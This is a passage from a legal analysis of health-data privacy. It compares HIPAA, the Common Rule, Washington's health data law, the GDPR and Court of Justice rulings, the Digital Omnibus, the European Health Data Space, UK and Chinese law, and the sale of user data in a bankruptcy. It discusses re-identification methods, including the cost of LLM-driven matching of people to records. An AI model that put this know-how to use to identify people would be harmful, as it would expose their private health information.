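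According to HHS, to link a record to a name, an attacker needs a distinctive record, another source that contains names, and a way to match the two. The combination of birth year, sex and the first three digits of a postcode is unique for about 0.04% of Americans, so an expert would not expect anyone in a study of 400 people to be unique on those details. Laboratory results can be very distinctive, but few outsiders have a named copy to compare them with.

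The same reasoning seems to count against a linked profile. Six years of posts make Nora's record distinctive, and anyone can compare it with the originals online. Reddit does not show her name, but her account may contain enough clues to find it, and an LLM can do the matching.

An expert's assessment concerns a particular recipient and setting. The expert might still approve the profile for use in a secure research environment with no web access, but should probably refuse to approve it for a public website.

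The rules also cover the linkage key. A clinic may label Nora's de-identified record P-0417 so that it can recognise the record later, but under Safe Harbor it may not build the code from her record number or other details about her. Giving an outsider the means to reverse the code counts as disclosing protected health information under HIPAA.

### Public posts in the United States

Nora's posts on Reddit are outside HIPAA, even when she writes about her illness, because Reddit is neither her insurer nor a health care provider. If her clinic copies the posts into her record, HIPAA protects the clinic's copies but not the originals. Unless it is working for a provider or health plan, a company that turns her posts into a psychiatric record is also outside HIPAA, even though its record may look exactly like the clinic's and contain much of the same information.

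Academic research has its own federal regulation, the Common Rule, which covers studies that participating US agencies conduct or fund. Its protections apply when researchers interact with people or use "identifiable private information" about them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or that it would not become public; the regulation's example is a medical record. A public Reddit post usually doesn't meet that definition. Even if a university's ethics board considers a post private, the Common Rule exempts secondary research on publicly available identifiable information. Another exemption covers researchers who record information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, and who do not contact or re-identify the people.

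Linking Nora's posts to her medical record brings much closer scrutiny than using the posts alone. The researchers have to approach her and obtain the record, so an ethics board normally reviews the whole project, including its use of the posts. A team that has only her posts may never need her consent, although the ethical objections to using them still apply.

States have begun to regulate companies that HIPAA does not cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information that reveals a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health. It expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data with an algorithm. A company needs consent to collect more of this data than a service the consumer requested requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell any of it. Consumers can demand that a company delete their data, and the company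 must pass the demand on to anyone it has shared the data with. They can also sue under the state's consumer protection law. Nevada has a similar law but does not let individuals sue under it.

The Washington Act seems to cover a company that diagnoses Nora from her posts, but it excludes publicly available information. The company could argue that she had published everything it used. She could answer that she never published the diagnosis, which the company's software produced. The Act's wording does not clearly settle which of them is right. The Act also exempts research in the public interest that an ethics board or similar body approves and monitors, so a university could do some things with her posts that a start-up could not.

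### Health data in the European Union

In Rotterdam, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both the social media posts and the clinical records in a linked profile. It applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, whether a hospital, a university or a start-up holds it. Health data belong to a special category that organisations may use only if one of the regulation's listed exceptions applies.

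The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted this category broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that data can be sensitive if someone could deduce sensitive information from them. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it ruled that orders for medicines sold only by pharmacies are health data, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company that labels Nora as probably bipolar is therefore using health data even if she has never had the condition.

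One exception covers sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. In the Meta case, the Court required that the person had clearly chosen to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. Nora's posts in an open Reddit community probably meet that standard, but posts in a closed support group would not.

The exception is still narrower than it looks:

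- It covers only what the person concerned has made public. Nora cannot make her sister's bipolar disorder public on her sister's behalf.
- It does not extend to everything else on the same subject. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not thereby allowed Facebook to use other data about it. By the same reasoning, a post about insomnia does not open Nora's clinic notes to anyone.
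- It lifts only the ban on using sensitive data. The organisation still needs an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs Nora's.

The usual exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data, which covers a linked profile, is explicit consent, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A separate exception covers scientific research, but it has to rest on EU or national law, so the conditions differ between member states. The GDPR requires safeguards for such research and mentions pseudonymisation as an example. It also lets a university refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research. If telling thousands of Reddit users about a study would take disproportionate effort, the researchers can publish the information instead, for example on a website.

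### When coded data are personal

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a team that receives Nora's profile under the code P-0417 will want to know whether the profile is personal data. The Court of Justice addressed this question in a September 2025 case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision.

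The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) covers a dispute over comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected and passed to Deloitte in coded form. The Court found that the comments related to the people who wrote them, because an opinion expresses a person's thinking and is closely linked to that person. It also found that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, since the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned. But the SRB should have informed those people even if Deloitte could not identify them, because that duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection. EUR-Lex's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025) records that the Court set aside the earlier judgment and sent the case back to the lower court.

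The case concerned a regulation that applies only to EU institutions. That regulation closely follows the GDPR, so lawyers expect the ruling to guide GDPR cases too, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*.

Under the ruling, Nora's profile is personal data for the Rotterdam university because the university has the linkage key. The university must tell her who will receive the profile, even if the recipients could never identify her. A second team without the key may be able to treat the data as anonymous if it gets only a row of word counts and works in a locked-down system. The case for anonymity is weak if the team gets six years of her posts word for word, because it can then find her account without the key.

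### An unfinished change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would write a version of this idea into the GDPR. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could.

The EU's data protection authorities objected to the new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a draft leaked in February 2026 showed member states were already planning to drop the definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus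 Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) disagreed with the authorities, criticising the retreat and complaining that regulators had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In an earlier Council paper, a new Article 29a would do this by moving the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. It would also ask the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, for an opinion on pseudonymisation. A later draft, in a note from the Council of the EU (2026), adds a paragraph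 on passing pseudonymised data to others, as a university does when it shares linked profiles.

The proposed GDPR changes are not yet law. The European Parliament has to settle its position before negotiations can start. Two of its committees share responsibility for the file, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. On 17 November 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. Until the institutions agree, the current definition and the Court's ruling apply.

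Another part of the package could matter more for people whose posts end up in training data. The member states' text would generally let companies rely on a legitimate interest, without asking for consent, when they use personal data for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by an Austrian privacy group, warns that this would include decades-old chats and social media posts, and data about people who have never been the company's customers. noyb campaigns against the change and describes it in the strongest terms. People would keep a right to object in some cases. The Brussels Times reports that the member states also added safeguards to a separate exception for sensitive data in AI. Whether a company could train a therapy chatbot on Nora's posts about insomnia would depend heavily on that exception.

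The package would also define scientific research by general principles and exempt researchers from certain duties. A broad definition could let a company that creates records from posts claim the same exemptions as a university.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, a separate EU law, will affect the clinical records in the linked profile. It came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research access apply from March 2029. Public bodies in each EU country will then decide who may use electronic health data for research and other approved purposes.

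A team that wants psychiatric records will apply for a permit. It will normally get anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if it can show it needs them. It will have to analyse pseudonymised records in a secure environment and may take out of that environment only results that do not identify anyone. The regulation prohibits users from trying to re-identify patients. It also bans some uses, including decisions about a person's insurance or employment that would harm them.

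Patients do not have to consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Member states may override the opt-out for certain important public purposes. Nora could therefore keep her hospital record out of most future studies with one request. The request would not affect her Reddit posts, because Reddit is not one of the health organisations that must supply data. Her posts will stay on an open website even after the law creates something like CRIS for clinical records across the EU.

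Data holders may also have to share research cohort data once the first results are published. A European university that builds linked profiles might eventually receive a request for them through this system, and it would need to have told participants about that possibility.

### Britain and China

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU. Section 171 of its Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. Researchers have a defence if they were testing how well the data were protected, meant no harm, reasonably believed the test was in the public interest, and promptly reported what they found.

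HIPAA has no equivalent of the British re-identification offence for outsiders who receive de-identified data, although California prohibits re-identifying such patient data. A colleague who recognises Nora by chance while reading a file has probably not committed the British offence, but one who searches for her Reddit account to confirm the guess might have. The offence is hard to detect, for the same reasons that data holders rarely discover broken agreements.

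China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats medical and health information as sensitive. To use it, an organisation needs a specific purpose, a real necessity and strict safeguards. If it relies on consent, it must get separate consent for using this information. The law allows reasonable use of information that people have made public, unless they refuse. If the use would have a major effect on their rights and interests, the organisation must get their consent.

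Wan and colleagues, based in Shanghai, turned Reddit users' posts into 502 psychiatric records. If the records are anonymous, as the ethics statement implies, the law does not cover the records. If someone could still identify the users, the legal questions would include whether writing a psychiatric record is a reasonable use of a public post and how much that use affects the person who wrote the post.

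### What cheap matching does to the legal tests

Whether a risk is "very small" and whether means are "reasonably likely to be used" both depend partly on how much it costs to identify someone. HHS gives the example of voter lists, which were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. An expert might therefore judge the same health data riskier in North Carolina. The preamble to the GDPR lists cost, time, available technology and technological developments among the factors to consider.

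LLM agents have searched for people at prices from under 50 cents to $4 each. At $4, someone could try to identify all 400 participants in a study for $1,600. LLMs can also do work that used to require a specialist. The ICO tells British organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent and can use the internet but has no specialist knowledge, and such a person can now use an LLM for that work. But a cheap attempt can still fail, and measured success rates vary too much for price alone to decide either legal test.

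One view is that the law can cover these changes without new wording. Under HIPAA, the expert must consider whatever information is reasonably available at the time, and some experts certify data only for a limited period because technology changes. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, including in light of new analytic techniques. Even Safe Harbor has a catch-all, which Palacios and colleagues argue already covers hospital abbreviations and building names that the list does not mention. They also argue that hospitals are legally required to remove them.

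Other researchers think the list is out of date. The regulation containing it dates from December 2000 and was last amended in June 2013. Jiang and colleagues, who studied the redacted notes from New York, argue that Safe Harbor was designed for tables and misses what an LLM can infer from the connections between details in a story. The catch-all does not fully answer this objection, because it covers only unique characteristics. Nora's details identify her only in combination, and Safe Harbor requires the clinic to act on a combination only if the clinic actually knows it could identify her.

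Critics of Safe Harbor have the better argument, because a rule that lets a clinic disregard published attacks cannot keep up with them. The expert method and the European test can adapt better, but only if someone reapplies them as attacks improve. HIPAA does not require experts to set an expiry date for their certificates. If a certificate does expire, HHS asks for a new assessment of future releases but does not treat data already released as inadequately protected. A file that an expert approved in 2022 may now be much easier to match, and its recipients can lawfully keep it.

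European law is stricter in principle, because anonymous data can become personal again as technology improves. In practice, a university would have to notice the change, and it could not retrieve copies it had already published. The Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that a method of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. LLMs have weakened the argument that re-identification takes too much effort. The argument that it is prohibited is still legally valid, but a prohibition would not deter an extortionist.

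### When a company fails

These rules all depend on someone remaining responsible for the data. If a company goes bankrupt, its users' data may be among the most valuable assets it has to sell.

Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy" (October 2026). It held users' chats rather than clinical records, but such chats can be just as intimate. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's "42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats" (November 2026). The company announced in "Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction" (December 2026) that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. User data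 will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information mainly when the company promised in its privacy policy not to transfer it. The court must approve any sale that would break that promise, after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to advise on privacy. Many companies make no such promise and state in their policies that data may pass to a buyer. Washington State's health data law does not require the usual signed authorisation when data are transferred in a bankruptcy, as long as the buyer complies with the law afterwards.

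If Nora's clinic failed instead, HIPAA would let it transfer her notes without her authorisation as part of a sale to another organisation that HIPAA covers or would cover after the sale. A start-up that held her linked profile with her consent, but did no work for a provider or health plan, would not face that limit on buyers. It could sell the profile, including the copies of her clinic notes, to any buyer allowed by its privacy policy, its agreement with her and state law.
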